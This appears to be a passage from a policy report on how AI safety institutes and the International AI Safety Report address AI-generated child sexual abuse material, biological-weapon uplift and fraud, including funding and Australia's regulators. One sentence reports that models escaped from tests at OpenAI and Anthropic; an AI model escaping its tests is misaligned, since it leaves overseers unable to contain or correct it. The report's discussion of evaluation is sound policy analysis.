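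| What it establishes | People already use AI to make the material | Criminals already use AI to impersonate people | Some models have expert-level knowledge of laboratory work |
| Main gap the writers admit | How common it is | How common it is and how much harm it does | Whether a model's help would lead to a usable weapon |

The biological studies are better designed. In one, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Early trials of marginal risk compared a model's help with the internet alone. They found little or no benefit from the model, but they were small and their participants may have been unrepresentative. A later trial by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with planning tasks used as a proxy for acquiring a weapon. Bengio and colleagues think larger studies are needed to confirm this.

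Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much a model helps with a task, while the CSAM evidence concerns a crime that people are already committing. A government can therefore learn from the review that AI-generated CSAM exists and that models are becoming more helpful with biological weapons, but not how much CSAM a new model would add or how likely a biological attack is.

Some of the gap on CSAM comes from the choice of sources. Neither edition's section on fake content gives the counts that IWF and NCMEC publish. Those counts can't establish how common the crime is, but they are stronger evidence of a trend than the concerns of 17 educators.

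The 2026 edition also warns that studying AI's help with weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The section on fake content has no similar explanation, although the law in Britain and the United States has prevented direct tests for CSAM. A reader could easily conclude that the evidence is thin only because victims do not come forward.

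### Why a review can cover more than an institute can test

Adding a subject to the review takes a few more pages and a writer who knows the published research. The writer doesn't need access to a model or permission to handle illegal images. An institute has to design a test for the subject and run it again whenever an important model appears. If it tests 12 models a year, a new subject means 12 more rounds of testing, compared with one more section in an annual review.

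*AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website, notes that institutes have to compete with well-funded AI companies for engineers and may need deeper access to models than companies volunteer. In 2024 Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK institute, argued that no single institution could deal with every risk from AI. Creating one "would be like duplicating government itself", he said, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* He wanted each part of government to handle the AI risks in its own field.

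A national institute can use the review to find research questions and compare safeguards, and can cite it as evidence that experts from many countries regard CSAM as a risk of general-purpose AI. But the institute can't use it to decide which harm to test first, because Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely, severe or in need of government action.

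The review also goes out of date quickly. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the Grok images, which appeared a few weeks before its release. It described AI systems as not yet capable of causing a loss of control, and it counts an incident as one only if nobody has a clear way to regain control. Models later escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those incidents did not meet the definition, but an institute planning its tests would need to know about them.

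### What academics and civil society asked for

Governments announced an international network of AI safety institutes in May 2024. The American institute asked outside experts for advice at a listening session on 13 September, two months before the network's first meeting. Alondra Nelson, who had argued that AI safety was always a broad term, was one of the session's two moderators.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises a discussion among participants from 15 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the National Fair Housing Alliance. They thought the American institute and the network should cover "a spectrum of risks and harms". They accepted that security risks could have far-reaching effects in future, but also wanted work on harms from current uses of AI. Some cited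 bias in language models and failures of AI in water supplies, and warned that such problems could grow if neglected.

Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery came up in the discussion of synthetic content. Suggestions included records of where an image came from, public education, and clearer penalties for people who knowingly make or spread harmful media. Records of origin can expose a fake, but an abuse image harms the child it shows even if it is correctly labelled. No child-protection group or bank was listed as a participant, which may be why the suggestions were fairly general.

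### The network's work on synthetic content

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) sets four priorities (research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries) but does not list any harms.

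Synthetic content was one of three main topics at the meeting, and the network published a research agenda on it. NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) gives CSAM, non-consensual sexual imagery, fraud and impersonation as examples of the harms. This partly met the request to cover a spectrum of harms, but the listening session probably did not prompt it, because President Biden's executive order had already directed the Commerce Department to work on synthetic content.

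Governments and foundations promised "more than $11 million" for the research.

| Funder | Commitment |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American foreign-aid agency | $3.8 million for one year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
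| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The total is $11.27 million if it includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. USAID's share was for responsible AI in the countries it assisted, and synthetic content was one part of that. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so researchers may never have received all of that share.

None of the funders set aside money for CSAM. Two of the agenda's three priorities were ways to show where content came from, such as digital watermarks. These could help a bank or a voter recognise a fake, but would do little about CSAM. The third priority, safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful content, was more relevant.

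The network did not test for CSAM or fraud at its first meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model. According to NIST, the test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and closed-domain hallucinations, a type of false statement. It was meant to show how small differences in method change the results. A later joint exercise partly concerned fraud. There is no public record of one on CSAM, and a direct test would have been illegal in several member countries.

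### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The United States had been its first chair. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, covers evaluation methods and does not mention synthetic content or any particular harm.

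The UK institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network's members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. This advice could improve a test for fraud as much as one for hacking skills. The network will next work on AI agents, which the UK institute's fraud test did not cover.

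Two articles by network members are relevant to common harms. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, including its effects on users. Participants in the 2024 listening session had asked for such tests, which suit CSAM because a service's filters matter as much as its model. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. By that standard, a CSAM test would be especially useful in the EU, where regulators can now act against companies with inadequate safeguards.

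### Australia's two bodies

Australia has separate bodies for online safety and AI safety. The online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, runs schemes to deal with severe online abuse (Department of Infrastructure, *eSafety Commissioner*). The AI Safety Institute opened in 2026 within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The regulator, eSafety, is responsible for enforcement against CSAM. In 2023 it drafted industry standards that covered the production, distribution and storage of synthetic abuse material made with generative AI. Covering production is important because Britain's Ofcom could not investigate illegal images created by the standalone Grok service. But eSafety (2026) acknowledges that its codes and standards on unlawful material cannot address systemic problems with intimate images of adults. A "nudify" app could therefore break the standards by producing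 images of children, but not of adults.

The regulator can also issue notices demanding information from companies. eSafety (2026) reports 27 one-off and 8 periodic notices since early 2022. Its March 2026 transparency report describes how four AI companion services protect children.

Australia's AI Safety Institute says on its *About us* page that it aims to test new AI models and applications, support regulators and agencies in responding to AI harms, and shape the development and governance of AI in Australia's interests. When ministers announced the institute in November 2025, they also wanted it to advise on changes to the law and to be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

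In principle, the institute could test an image generator and pass the results to eSafety for use in an investigation. No known public agreement sets out such an arrangement, so it is unclear who would decide what to test or whether the institute would work on CSAM at all. Earlier, in October 2024, eSafety (2024) responded to a proposal by the institute's parent department for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, an approach the government later abandoned.

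EducationHQ reported that by mid-2026 government agencies had begun testing powerful AI models, but it did not say what they tested for. The government was also moving to ban "nudify" apps, and Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was campaigning to make it a crime to use or supply technology that generates CSAM.
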